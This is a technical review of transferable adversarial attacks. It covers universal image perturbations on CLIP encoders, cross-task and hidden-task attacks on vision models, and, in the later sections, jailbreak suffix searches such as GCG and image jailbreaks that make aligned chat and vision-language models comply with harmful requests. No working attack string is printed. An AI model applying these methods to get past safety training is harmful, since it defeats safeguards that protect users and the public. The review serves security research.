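Large surrogate sets are especially attractive for a universal perturbation because the attacker computes it only once. In *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025), Huang, Erfani and colleagues keep a pool of N CLIP image encoders but use only k of them at each step.

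For a non-targeted attack, they minimise the similarity between an encoder's embedding of the original image and its embedding of the altered one:

minimise the average of sim(fᵢ(x + δ), fᵢ(x)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 12/255

This loss needs no labels. Different encoders produce embeddings of different lengths, so the attack averages their losses instead of their embeddings.

The choice of encoders is a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to choose between slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler should favour machines that have paid well but also try those with few plays so far. X-Transfer gives encoder i the score

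Rᵢ + √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where Rᵢ is a running average of its recent losses, nᵢ is how often the attack has chosen it, and n is the total number of choices. A high loss means that the perturbation has hardly changed the encoder's embedding, so the first term favours encoders that are hard to fool. The second favours those the attack has rarely used.

Suppose the attack has chosen an encoder 400 times. Encoder A has an average loss of 0.6 over 100 choices, and encoder B has an average loss of 0.2 over 10. Their scores are about 0.95 and 1.29, so the attack chooses B next, even though B seems easier to fool.

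Each step works as follows:

1. Compute the score of every encoder and choose the k highest.
2. Add the perturbation to a batch of 1,024 images and compute the loss for each chosen encoder.
3. Update the running averages and counts.
4. Move the perturbation by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers the average loss, and trim it to the budget.

The attack makes one pass through ImageNet, or about 1,250 steps. With k = 4, this takes about 5.1 million gradient evaluations, compared with 20.5 million if every step used all 16 encoders in the smallest pool.

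### X-Transfer's results

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on eight datasets and nine CLIP encoders from outside the pool. The encoders classified images without further training (zero-shot classification) by comparing each image's embedding with the embeddings of the class names. The success rate is the relative drop in performance, so if accuracy falls from 60% to 15%, the success rate is 75%.

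The captioning and question-answering columns in the next table are averages over four multimodal models (OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2) and two datasets per task. X-Transfer wasn't optimised on either task.

| Pool size N | Encoders per step k | Zero-shot classification | Captioning | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.4% | 18.7% | 21.4% |
| 16 | 4 | 69.2% | 30.1% | 28.6% |
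| 32 | 8 | 73.6% | 34.8% | 36.9% |
| 64 | 16 | 75.6% | 40.7% | 35.6% |

For zero-shot classification, increasing the number of encoders from 1 to 16 raised the average success rate by about 5 points per doubling. Going from 16 to 32 added 4.4 points, and going from 32 to 64 added 2.0, so growth here is slower than logarithmic. Datasets of very small images also raise the averages. With 64 encoders, the success rate was 97.8% on CIFAR-100 but 63.4% on ImageNet, where going from 32 to 64 encoders added less than a point.

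The attack on captioning kept improving with the largest pool, but question answering became slightly harder to disrupt. On VizWiz, a set of questions blind people asked about their own photographs, the attack was weaker with N = 64 than with N = 32 on all four models.

A multimodal model's vulnerability depends on more than its image encoder. OpenFlamingo and LLaVA use the same encoder, but with N = 64 the captioning score on one dataset dropped by 53.3% for OpenFlamingo and 29.6% for LLaVA. MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2 also share an encoder, but MiniGPT-4's score dropped by 28.6% and BLIP2's by 64.1%. The language model, the way it connects to the encoder, or the image resolution must account for the difference.

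Several of the victims are closely related to the surrogates. For example, one victim is a very large transformer trained on the MetaCLIP dataset, and the 64-encoder pool contains seven smaller transformers trained on MetaCLIP data. The attacker could not inspect the victims, but the results may not carry over to encoders trained with a very different method.

The comparison with earlier attacks is also unequal. The best earlier attack reached 51.6% on zero-shot classification with a single surrogate, close to the 48.4% that Huang and colleagues got with one encoder. Huang and colleagues' lead therefore comes from their larger pool of surrogates, not from a better loss function.

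### Does choosing k encoders save what it should?

If all encoders took equally long, using k of N would take k/N of the computation. Huang and colleagues measured computation for the pool of 16 in GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). The expected times below are k/16 of the 8.0 GPU-days measured for k = 16.

| Encoders per step | Expected GPU-days | Measured GPU-days |
|---|---|---|
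| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 4.0 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The claim is only roughly true. Going from four to eight encoders barely increased the time, while going from eight to twelve tripled it. Huang and colleagues list possible causes as loading model weights, communication between processors, and the choice of encoders, which vary in size.

Even so, with k = 1, the attack took only about 4% of the time needed for the whole pool, and success was close to the best result for that pool. The default of k = 4 took more than seven times as long as k = 1, with little apparent benefit.

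The bandit rule contributes much less than the pool. Choosing encoders at random succeeded 66.9% of the time, against 69.2% for the bandit and 69.0% for a simpler rule based on the same losses. Since a single surrogate gives 48.4%, random choice accounts for 18.5 of the 20.8 points gained with the bandit, or almost 90%. These figures suggest that variety in the pool matters most, although Huang and colleagues call the loss-based reward the primary driver of the method's success.

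### Choosing and weighting the surrogates

If variety matters more than number, the attacker can try to choose surrogates with dissimilar gradients. A simple procedure is to compute every candidate's gradients on a small set of images, start with one model, and repeatedly add the candidate whose gradients have the lowest average cosine similarity with those of the models already chosen. For 64 candidates and 100 images, this takes 6,400 gradient evaluations, the same number as attacking two and a half images with 64 surrogates for 40 steps.

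By the formula for correlated models, 16 surrogates with a correlation of 0.05 are equivalent to about 9 independent ones. That is almost twice the equivalent number for 64 surrogates with a correlation of 0.2, and the smaller set uses a quarter of the computation per step. These correlations are invented, but they show how a small, varied set could outperform a large one.

A surrogate can differ from the others just because it is a poor guide to the victim, so dissimilarity alone is not enough. In tests by Huang and colleagues, perturbations from convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, whereas those from transformers also worked on convolutional encoders. The bandit rule chose transformers most often, and its ten most frequent choices came from several training datasets. Very dissimilar gradients also conflict more, so the attacker may need more steps or one of the remedies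 for gradient conflict.

An attacker who can see the victim's outputs can use a few queries to adjust the weight given to each surrogate. The attacker computes a perturbation with equal weights, submits the altered image, and then tries again with more weight on one surrogate. If the victim's confidence in the correct label drops, the attacker keeps the change. If not, the attacker tries another surrogate.

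With four surrogates and ten steps, each trial takes 40 gradient evaluations and one query. Ten trials take 400 gradient evaluations and ten queries per image, compared with the 5,000 queries that Square Attack may need in AutoAttack. The search needs far fewer queries because it adjusts four weights instead of thousands of pixels, but it can find only perturbations that some weighting of the surrogates produces. If the victim returns only a label, most failed trials give no sign of progress.

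## Reaching tasks the attack was not built for

An attacker who has only image classifiers to work with may want to fool an object detector or a depth estimator. A classifier gives one label per image, a detector gives a list of labelled boxes, and a depth estimator gives a distance for every pixel. Each task has its own loss and needs its own correct answers, which few datasets provide for several tasks on the same images. A perturbation built with one task's loss may also have little effect on another task, because changing the predicted label from "cat" to "dog" doesn't require changing the animal's outline. Attacks meant to work across tasks therefore need an objective that isn't tied to one task, and most base it on a network's internal features.

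### Flattening a feature map

Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, use an ordinary classifier as the surrogate and ignore its output. Their attack will

minimise std(Fₖ(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Fₖ is the feature map at layer k, the grid of numbers that the layer computes from the image, and std is the standard deviation of those numbers. They compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects in it. At each step, the attacker runs the surrogate as far as layer k, computes the standard deviation, carries its gradient back to the pixels and moves them in the direction that lowers it. The attack needs no labels. The layers after k never run, so a step takes less computation than a full gradient evaluation.

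Later layers detect patterns by taking weighted sums of features. Suppose three features have values of 1, 2 and 9, and a detector weights them by −1, 0 and 1, which gives a score of 8. Flattening the features by moving each value halfway to their mean of 4 gives 2.5, 3 and 6.5, and the score drops to 4. Flattening lowers a score whenever the weights are positively correlated with the features, as they tend to be when the pattern is present. But the correct label's score may not fall further than other labels' scores, so whether the output changes has to be tested.

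The middle layers of VGG-16 worked best. In the early layers the budget prevents much flattening, and in the late layers the standard deviation is already small. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the layer by how much its standard deviation falls during the attack. The attacker can measure this drop without a victim model.

The dispersion reduction experiments used three classifiers as surrogates (VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152) to attack five object detectors and two segmentation models, with a budget of 16 on the 0 to 255 scale. The attack lowered the detectors' mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 100 for finding and labelling objects, to an average of 12.8, and the segmentation models' mean IoU to an average of 20.0. The best competing attacks, which raise the classifier's usual loss on randomly transformed images, lowered them to 16.7 and 25.9.

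Those two averages mix runs of 20 steps with runs of 100, while dispersion reduction always had 100. In the 100-step runs alone, the other attacks average 14.7 for detection and 23.3 for segmentation, which shrinks dispersion reduction's lead to about two points and three points. A strong attack on a classifier's own loss therefore does much of the damage to other tasks that dispersion reduction does. Dispersion reduction may still need less computation. In a separate test on four detectors, Lu and colleagues report that 20 steps of it did more damage than 500 steps of the other attacks.

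Their most demanding test used Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose models they couldn't inspect. They altered 100 images for each of four tasks and compared the service's output with its output for the unaltered images. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, agreement fell to 23% for image labels and 35% for explicit-content ratings, and the service read 4.1% of words correctly. With the best competing attack, these figures were 39%, 57% and 15.9%. For object detection, the two attacks differed by less than four points, which is too little to mean much with 100 images.

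### Moving attention to neglected regions

Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024), in *Cross-Task Attack*, argue that different tasks rely on different regions of an image. An attack on one task may only shift the model's attention from a region that matters to that task to a region that matters to another. Their attack tries to shift it to regions that no task uses:

1. Run a classifier, a detector and a segmentation model on the unaltered image. For each one, compute a Grad-CAM map, a standard estimate of how much each region influences the output.
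2. Average the three maps and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1.
3. Subtract this shared map from 1, so that neglected regions get high values.
4. Train a generator whose altered images give a ResNet-50 classifier an attention map as close as possible to the inverted one.

The training needs no labels, but the averaging in step 2 is a weak point. If a region has a value of 0.9 for one task and zero for the other two, its average is 0.3, and without rescaling its inverted value is 0.7. The attack would then move attention towards a region that one task depends on heavily. Using the highest of the three values instead would avoid this.

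The next table shows results at a budget of 16. The "classification attack" combines several methods for improving transfer and uses the correct class labels.

| Victim and measure | No attack | Dispersion reduction | Classification attack | Cross-Task Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, accuracy | 72.9 | 46.2 | 0.7 | 7.5 |
| YOLOv3 detector, mAP | 59.4 | 38.0 | 27.1 | 19.5 |
| Faster R-CNN detector, mAP | 51.2 | 30.9 | 18.9 | 16.5 |
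| DeepLabv3 segmentation, mean IoU | 76.3 | 59.1 | 38.1 | 32.1 |
| FCN segmentation, mean IoU | 70.3 | 50.0 | 29.5 | 22.7 |

The attack built for classification again does well on the other tasks. At a budget of 10, it comes within half a point of Cross-Task Attack on Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3. The training used attention maps from all three tasks, so the test covered new victim models but no new tasks.

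Dispersion reduction did far less damage here than in Lu and colleagues' tests on the same dataset (PASCAL VOC) and at the same budget. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, they lowered Faster R-CNN to 2.8 and DeepLabv3 to 21.8. The YOLOv3 results are nearly the same in the two studies, at 38.2 and 38.0. Different versions of the victim models could explain the discrepancies, which make figures for cross-task attacks hard to compare between papers.

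### Attacking a pretrained encoder

Many developers now freeze a large pretrained image encoder and train only a small head for each task. An attacker who knows the encoder can apply X-Transfer's loss to it alone, computing a perturbation for each image that makes the encoder's output as different as possible from its output on the original image. Each step takes one gradient evaluation of the encoder, however many heads there are.

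*Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025) compares the two approaches on DINOv2, a widely used encoder. Attacks through a task's own head did the most damage to that task but transferred poorly to other tasks. In most of the six example images, an attack on classification barely changed the segmentation outlines and altered only the predicted class. An attack on segmentation did not change the classification in three of the six. Attacks on the encoder significantly degraded several tasks. The perturbations were small, with a root-mean-square change of about 2.6 on the 0 to 255 scale.

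An attack that wasn't built for a task is somewhat weaker on it than one that was. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025) targets the attention layers inside DINOv2 and tests the result on depth estimation and segmentation, among other tasks. Its attack did not outperform one made specifically for depth estimation. The damage to each task depended on which parts of the attention layers the attack targeted.

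A large change in the encoder's output may not harm a particular task. Suppose an encoder outputs two features, with values 3 and 1, and one head reads only the first while another reads only the second. A perturbation that lowers the second feature from 1 to -4 ruins the second head's input but leaves the first head's input unchanged. *Beyond Classification* (2025), which studies a defence that cleans images before they reach the encoder, measures both the similarity between the encoder's summary features before and after the attack and the performance of each task.

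Owners of such systems have few ways to harden them. *Dithering Defense* (2026) gives the example of PaliGemma, a vision-language model built around a frozen encoder. Adversarially training the encoder would require retraining the whole model, so the paper proposes altering the incoming image instead.

### Attacking a hidden task

The encoder attack damages tasks indiscriminately. Zhe and colleagues want to disrupt only the hidden task, such as the gender-and-age estimate at the building entrance, and leave the visible tasks working. Their attacker has access to the backbone, the visible heads, and labelled data for the visible tasks.

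Their method relies on catastrophic forgetting, a network's loss of an old skill when further training covers only other tasks. The attacker copies the backbone B and trains the copy on the visible tasks alone, which gives a new backbone B′ that has partly lost the hidden one. Gradient steps like those of PGD then look for a perturbation that makes the original backbone produce the forgetful features:

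minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖₂ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Some tasks are hard to forget, so a stronger version of the attack moves the target further in the same direction, to B(x) + β(B′(x) − B(x)). If forgetting moves a feature from 3 to 2.5 and β is 20, the target is −7. The attacker also adds the visible tasks' losses to the objective, weighted by γ, to keep those tasks accurate. Since the attacker can't measure success on the hidden task, Zhe and colleagues choose β and γ by watching the visible tasks, and allow accuracy on those tasks to fall by at most 10 percentage points.

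The experiments tested a ResNet-18 backbone on five yes-or-no attributes of faces (CelebA) and three properties of clothes (DeepFashion), hiding one task at a time, with an attack budget of 8. The table shows the average accuracy on the hidden task when the visible heads are white-box and linear. "Feature distance" pushes a layer's features as far as possible from their original values.

| Attack | Faces | Clothes |
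|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4% | 79.5% |
| Feature distance | 64.0% | 42.0% |
| Dispersion reduction | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| Attack on a visible task | 63.7% | 48.3% |
| Forgetting | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Forgetting, strengthened (β = 20, γ = 1) | 34.4% | 22.0% |

The plain version is weaker than attacks that aren't designed to single out the hidden task. It lowered accuracy on smiling from 92.1% to 49.2%, but on wearing lipstick only from 93.0% to 88.3%. Sex was among the visible tasks when lipstick was hidden, so the copy may have kept features that both tasks use. The strengthened version worked on every task, and with black-box access to the visible heads it still lowered the averages to 42.3% and 20.9%.

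Accuracy on the visible tasks rose to an average of 99.8% for faces and 95.5% for clothes, well above the model's normal performance. Zhe and colleagues credit the attacker's extra training data. But they apparently used the same tenth of each dataset to train the copy and to make the attacked images, so the copy may have memorised the right answers. The γ term also pushes each image directly towards its correct visible labels. The benefit would probably be smaller on new, unlabelled images.

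For someone who wants privacy, an accuracy of 34.4% on yes-or-no questions is worse than one near 50%, because anyone who knew about the attack could reverse the answers and be correct about 66% of the time.

### One model, many instructions

A unified vision-language model performs different tasks depending on the written instruction it receives. An attacker who uploads an altered image may not know which instruction someone will later use with it. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CrossVLAD, a benchmark for this situation. It has 3,000 photographs from the MSCOCO dataset and 79 pairs of categories, such as cat and dog or bicycle and motorcycle. In each photograph, the attacker has to make the model treat one object from the first category as if it belonged to the second.

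Zhao and colleagues chose objects that fill 10% to 50% of the image and appear in at least three of its five captions, and left out photographs that already contained the target category. GPT-4 wrote a new caption for each image as if the target had replaced the original object, for use by attacks that need a target text. The attack has to succeed on four tasks:

- **Captioning:** the caption mentions the target category and not the original one.
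- **Detection:** the model finds an object of the target category where the original object is.
- **Region categorisation:** given the object's box, the model names the target category.
- **Localisation:** asked to find the target category, the model points to the original object.

The main measure, CTSR-4, is the joint success rate over the four tasks. CTSR-3 requires success on at least three.

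Their own attack, CRAFT, uses none of the four outputs. It takes the encoder's features for the patches that cover the object and compares them with text embeddings of the category names. PGD then lowers the loss

max(0, sim(features, other categories) − sim(features, target) + 0.9)

If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.2, the loss is 1.0. The margin of 0.9 is large, so the attack continues long after the target's similarity exceeds the others. The next table compares CRAFT on Florence-2, one of three models tested, with attacks on each task's own loss. All the attacks use white-box access, and CRAFT uses 100 steps and a budget of 16/255.

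| Loss used | Captioning | Detection | Region category | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region category | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Localisation | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| CRAFT | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

The captioning attack shows that success on one task is a poor predictor of success on the others. The region-category attack comes within about five points of CRAFT's joint rate, even though it was probably not at full strength, since CRAFT beat it by almost 15 points on the task it was built for. Most of CRAFT's strength comes from restricting the features to the object, and its joint rate fell to 15.0% with features from the whole image. The attacker doesn't need a perfect box, since boxes from an ordinary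 detector gave 45%.

CRAFT's joint success rates on the other two models were 48.5% for UnifiedIO-2 and 28.6% for OFA. The UnifiedIO-2 figures can't all be right. If the attack succeeded on all four tasks for 48.5% of images and on exactly three for another 16.7%, it must have averaged at least 2.44 successes per image, but the success rates for the four tasks add up to only 2.40.

A later study, *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), also reports lower joint rates for CRAFT, at 35.5% on Florence-2, 40.5% on UnifiedIO-2 and 20.4% on OFA. Its own attack, CoEvoAttack, reached 44.3%, 51.0% and 22.4% on the same models. CoEvoAttack keeps nine perturbations per image, improves each by gradient steps, and repeatedly mixes and randomly alters the best. It does something similar with text embeddings close to the original category, and the perturbation then has to move away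 from them.

CoEvoAttack had a budget of 32/255. The results for the older attacks other than CRAFT are identical to those of Zhao and colleagues, who used 16/255. At 16/255, CoEvoAttack's joint rate on Florence-2 was 44.1%, below the 47.1% that Zhao and colleagues first reported for CRAFT. CoEvoAttack's nine perturbations and 100 steps also take about 900 gradient evaluations per image instead of 100. The extra perturbations helped very little, since varying only the text embeddings gave 44.0%.

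At a budget of 4/255, Lin and colleagues' attack succeeded on 63.6% of images for localisation but on at most 2.6% for each of the other tasks. A model can evidently point to a cat when asked for a dog while still describing the cat correctly, so success on localisation alone is poor evidence that the attack has changed how the model identifies the object.

### What was unseen in each test

These attacks all cross tasks in some sense, but the attackers started with very different knowledge.

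| Test | Task | Head | Backbone | What else the attacker had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion reduction, public models | Unseen | Unseen | Different from the surrogate, sometimes the same family | Nothing |
| Dispersion reduction, Google Cloud Vision | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen | Nothing |
| Cross-Task Attack | Used in training | Unseen | Victim models not used in training | Training images from the detection and segmentation dataset |
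| Encoder attacks on DINOv2 | Unseen | Unseen | Known exactly | Nothing |
| Hidden-task attack | Unseen | Unseen | Known exactly | Labels for the visible tasks |
| CRAFT | Output not used | Known | Known exactly | A box around the object |

In the last three rows, the perturbation only has to transfer from the features to a head that uses those same features. That is a realistic threat where developers reuse public encoders, but it is much easier than attacking an unknown network. Results for dispersion reduction give only a rough idea of the difference, because the datasets differ. With the exact backbone and a budget of 8, it lowered accuracy on the face attributes by 30 percentage points. In Zeng and colleagues' tests, with a different backbone and a budget of 10, it lowered the accuracy of two ImageNet classifiers by only 5.5 and 7.1 points.

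Three of the detectors Lu and colleagues tested use ResNet-50, which is in the same family as one of the surrogates, ResNet-152. On MSCOCO images, attacks built on ResNet-152 lowered these detectors' mAP to an average of 4.0, compared with 3.7 for attacks built on VGG-16, so belonging to the same family gave no advantage. Shared training data may matter more, because the surrogates were trained on ImageNet and developers usually start detectors and segmentation models from backbones trained on it too. X-Transfer, which also reached captioning and question answering, had several victims closely related to its surrogates.

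Google Cloud Vision is the only victim here whose backbone was completely unknown, and even it may have been trained on similar photographs. A clearer test would attack two victims on the same task, one with the surrogate's backbone and one with a backbone of a different design trained on different data. The difference between the two success rates would measure how much the attack depends on the shared backbone.

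## One text string for many prompts and language models

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can raise a pixel value from 100 to 101 but can't change a token by a similarly small amount, so the small steps of PGD have no direct counterpart in text. An attacker also can't keep the change invisible by limiting it to a budget ε, because a reader will notice almost any replaced word.

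Universal perturbations have a close equivalent in text. In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), Wallace, Feng and colleagues used gradients to find short token sequences that push a model towards a chosen output when added to any input. On a dataset of sentence pairs, their sequences lowered a model's accuracy from 89.94% to 0.55% on pairs where one sentence implies the other.

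Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets such a model to comply anyway. An attack on a text classifier has to preserve the meaning of the text, because changing the meaning could also change the correct label. A jailbreak can add any text after a harmful request, because the model should still refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) therefore searches for a single string of arbitrary tokens that works on several models when placed after many different requests.

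### Greedy coordinate gradient

Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), doesn't aim at one particular harmful answer, because many different answers would count as compliance. It aims only at the opening words, and looks for the string s that will

minimise Σⱼ Σₖ −log pₖ(oⱼ | qⱼ + s) over s

where qⱼ is request j, oⱼ is an opening that agrees to it, and pₖ is the probability that model k gives to that opening. A model that has begun by agreeing usually goes on to comply, but not always, so a low loss doesn't guarantee success.

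With one request and one model, a step works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the choice of token at each position in the string. This gives an estimate of how much every possible replacement would change the loss.
2. Make a shortlist of promising replacements for each position.
3. Draw a random set of candidates from the shortlists, each of which replaces a single token.
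4. Run the model on every candidate and keep the one with the lowest loss.

The fourth part is necessary because the gradient approximates the effect of small changes, and a replacement is a large change. Suppose the loss is 2.0, and the gradient predicts that replacements A, B and C will lower it by 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. When the attacker tries them, A might raise the loss to 2.2, while B lowers it to 1.8 and C to 1.9, so GCG would keep B.

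An earlier method, AutoPrompt, is almost the same as GCG, except that it picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there. This restriction makes it much less effective. With equal numbers of candidates, one string from AutoPrompt worked on 35% of new requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open chat model from Meta, compared with 84% for one from GCG.

To optimize one string for several requests, GCG limits the length of each request's gradient, then adds the gradients together to shortlist replacement tokens. The limit keeps any one request from dominating the shortlists. GCG then chooses between candidate strings by adding up their losses across the requests. It doesn't limit these losses, so a request whose loss varies widely between candidates can still determine which candidate is chosen.

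Several models can share the shortlists only if they have the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. With different tokenisers, the thousandth entry in each model's gradient may refer to a different piece of text, so adding the gradients is meaningless. The attacker can still add the losses, which are single numbers, but a replacement that is one token for one model may be three for another. Zou and colleagues combined models from the Vicuna and Guanaco families, which share a tokeniser.

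*SEP-Attack* (2026) attributes the scarcity of transfer attacks on text classifiers to the same two causes, discrete tokens and differing tokenisers. One of the few such attacks it describes looks for word-replacement rules that change the predictions of a set of classifiers. These rules don't depend on a tokeniser because they apply to whole words, but *SEP-Attack* criticises the method's low success rate.

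### Counting the passes

For one request and one model, a GCG step takes one gradient evaluation plus a forward pass for each candidate. Zou and colleagues tried 512 candidates in each of 500 steps. The table shows the number of passes, assuming every request is included from the first step.

| What the string has to work for | Forward passes per step | Backward passes per step | Forward passes in 500 steps |
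|---|---|---|---|
| 1 request, 1 model | 513 | 1 | 256,500 |
| 25 requests, 1 model | 12,825 | 25 | 6.4 million |
| 25 requests, 2 models | 25,650 | 50 | 12.8 million |
| 25 requests, 4 models | 51,300 | 100 | 25.7 million |

Nearly all the computation goes into trying candidates. If a forward and a backward pass take equally long, attacking a single request takes the equivalent of about 128,500 gradient evaluations, compared with 100 for attacking an image with 100 steps of PGD. Each pass through a chat model also usually takes far more computation than a pass through an image classifier.

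The second row is 25 times the first, so a shared string takes as many passes as separate strings would, just like a shared image perturbation. In practice GCG needs fewer, because it starts with one request and adds another only when the string works for all the current ones. If it added requests at even intervals, each step would use an average of 13, and the total number of passes would fall by about half.

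Reusing a string on new requests saves more. On Vicuna-7B, a string computed from 25 requests worked on 98% of 100 new ones. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the shared string worked on 84% of requests, compared with 56% for strings computed separately for each request. The requests in the two tests weren't identical, but that alone can't explain a 28-point gap. A search on one request may get stuck more often than a search that adds requests gradually.

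### Cheaper ways to find a string

Trying candidates takes almost all the passes, so an attack can be made faster by trying fewer of them on the victim. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) does this with a smaller draft model. The attack measures how closely the draft model's results agree with the victim's on the candidates. The better they agree, the more candidates the attacker can discard using the draft model's results alone.

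The saving depends on the size of the draft model. If the draft model needs a tenth of the victim's computation (an invented figure) and the victim still scores 100 of the 512 candidates, a step takes the equivalent of about 51 + 100 = 151 of the victim's passes instead of 512, which is 3.4 times faster. The speedup in this example cannot exceed a factor of ten, because the draft model has to score every candidate. A poor draft model can also discard the best replacement, and the search then needs more steps.

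Another approach reuses earlier searches. Liu, Xie and colleagues, in *Advancing Adversarial Suffix Transfer Learning on Aligned Large Language Models*, split the search into two stages. The first ignores the content of any particular request, and the second adapts the result to the request at hand. A string found on one model can also serve as the starting point on another, even if it doesn't succeed there, as long as it is a better start than an arbitrary string.

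Suppose a search from scratch takes 500 steps, and 400 of them are nearly the same for every request. Running 50 separate searches takes 25,000 steps. Running the 400 shared steps once, then the other 100 for each request, takes 400 + 50 × 100 = 5,400. The real saving depends on how much the searches have in common.

The third approach, also used by the image generators, is to train a network to produce the attack. AmpleGCG and AdvPrompter, both from 2024, train a language model to write the strings. AmpleGCG trains on strings that succeeded at some point in a GCG search, including many that GCG would have dropped in favour of a string with a lower loss. AdvPrompter learns to write readable strings and trains without the victim's gradients. After training, both produce strings for a new request in seconds.

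Like the image generators, AmpleGCG needs more computation during preparation so that it needs less for each new request. If the attacker runs GCG on 300 requests to collect examples, and training adds comparatively little, the generator starts to save computation after about 300 new requests.

### Do strings transfer between chat models?

GCG became well known mainly because its strings also worked on commercial models that the attackers couldn't inspect. The next table gives the success rates on five of these models over 388 harmful requests. The rates are historical, since newer models have replaced all five.

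| What the tester adds to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| The better of two strings from Vicuna models | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| One string from Vicuna and Guanaco models | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
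| Any of the available strings | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The most widely quoted rates come from the last row, where a request counts as a success if any one of several strings works. For PaLM-2, Zou and colleagues also drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of the eight complied. A single string succeeded much less often. Elsewhere the paper gives rates of 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, which don't match its table.

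Using more surrogates didn't help on every model either. Adding the Guanaco models raised the success rate on Claude 1 by 35 points but lowered it on GPT-4 by about five. The comparison included only two or three strings, so some of these changes could be luck.

The following year, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* checked the claim on 13 open models and found that transfer among them was inconsistent. It also found that models fine-tuned for safety on examples of good answers were much easier to jailbreak than models trained with preference optimisation, which uses comparisons between better and worse answers. Preference-optimised models were extremely hard to jailbreak, even with strings computed on the model itself.

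Preference optimisation can't be a complete defence, though, because Meta used it for Llama-2-7B-Chat, and one GCG string still worked on that model for 84% of new requests. The two studies' findings on transfer conflict less than their titles suggest, since Zou and colleagues' own results range from 2% to 87%. Their strings sometimes transferred, but the later test shows that an attacker can't rely on this.

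### When transfer occurs

The simplest explanation is that the surrogate and the victim are related. Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's answers, so it is partly a copy of GPT-3.5, the commercial model on which the strings worked best. Zou and colleagues propose this explanation and suggest testing it by making similar copies of Claude and GPT-4. In one comparison, a string from LLaMA models fine-tuned on Claude's answers had the highest average success rate on a group of black-box victims. This shows that the choice of surrogate matters, but not whether the string worked especially well on Claude, because the rate is an average over several victims.

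A string can also overfit its surrogates. In the run with four surrogates, success on black-box models rose during the first half of the search and then fell, while the loss on the surrogates kept dropping. Iterative attacks on a single image classifier behave the same way. Stopping early would save computation and improve transfer, but the attacker can't tell when to stop without querying a victim.

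Some strings may transfer because they carry meaning. Zou and colleagues noticed that strings computed on several requests and models more often contained fragments that read like instructions, which any language model could follow. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023), an early study of internal features, found that the strings lay close to the text they were meant to produce and to other text with a similar meaning. This is consistent with the explanation, but the study doesn't test transfer and describes it as an open problem.

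The starting assumption had changed by 2025, when Lin, Han and colleagues took it as given in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks* that jailbreaks from open models don't consistently work on commercial ones, and asked why. They study intent perception, which is whether a model still recognizes the purpose of a request after the string is added. A string that hides the purpose from the surrogate model may not hide it from a target model with different training.

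Commercial systems may also filter inputs before they reach the model, in which case a string has to get past both the filter and the model to succeed. Zou and colleagues suspected that Claude's chat interface had such a filter. None of the success rates from 2023 or 2024 is a reasonable estimate for a chat model released in 2026.

### Images that jailbreak vision-language models

Images seemed a promising way around the difficulty because pixels can change gradually and image perturbations often transfer between classifiers. *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) optimised images that make a vision-language model comply with many harmful requests. Each step takes one gradient evaluation per request and model, and there are no candidates to try.

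Schaeffer and colleagues attacked and tested more than 40 open models. The attack worked every time on the models it targeted. It needed fewer than 500 steps whether or not the developers had trained the language model to refuse harmful requests. But the attack images had almost no effect on any other model, even one with the same image encoder or the same language model.

They then computed three images, each on eight models. Every image worked on all eight models used to compute it and on none of the models outside that set. They find it striking that attacking eight models took about as many steps as attacking one, but each step takes eight times as many gradient evaluations.

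Attack images did transfer between very closely related models. Another language model, Claude 3 Opus, scored how harmful and useful the answers were. An image computed on one model raised that model's score to about 87.5%. On three models that started from the same weights and differed only in some extra training data, the same image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The image also worked less well when the attacked model was trained for longer. After three passes through the training data instead of one, the score was only about 40%, compared with 30% without an attack.

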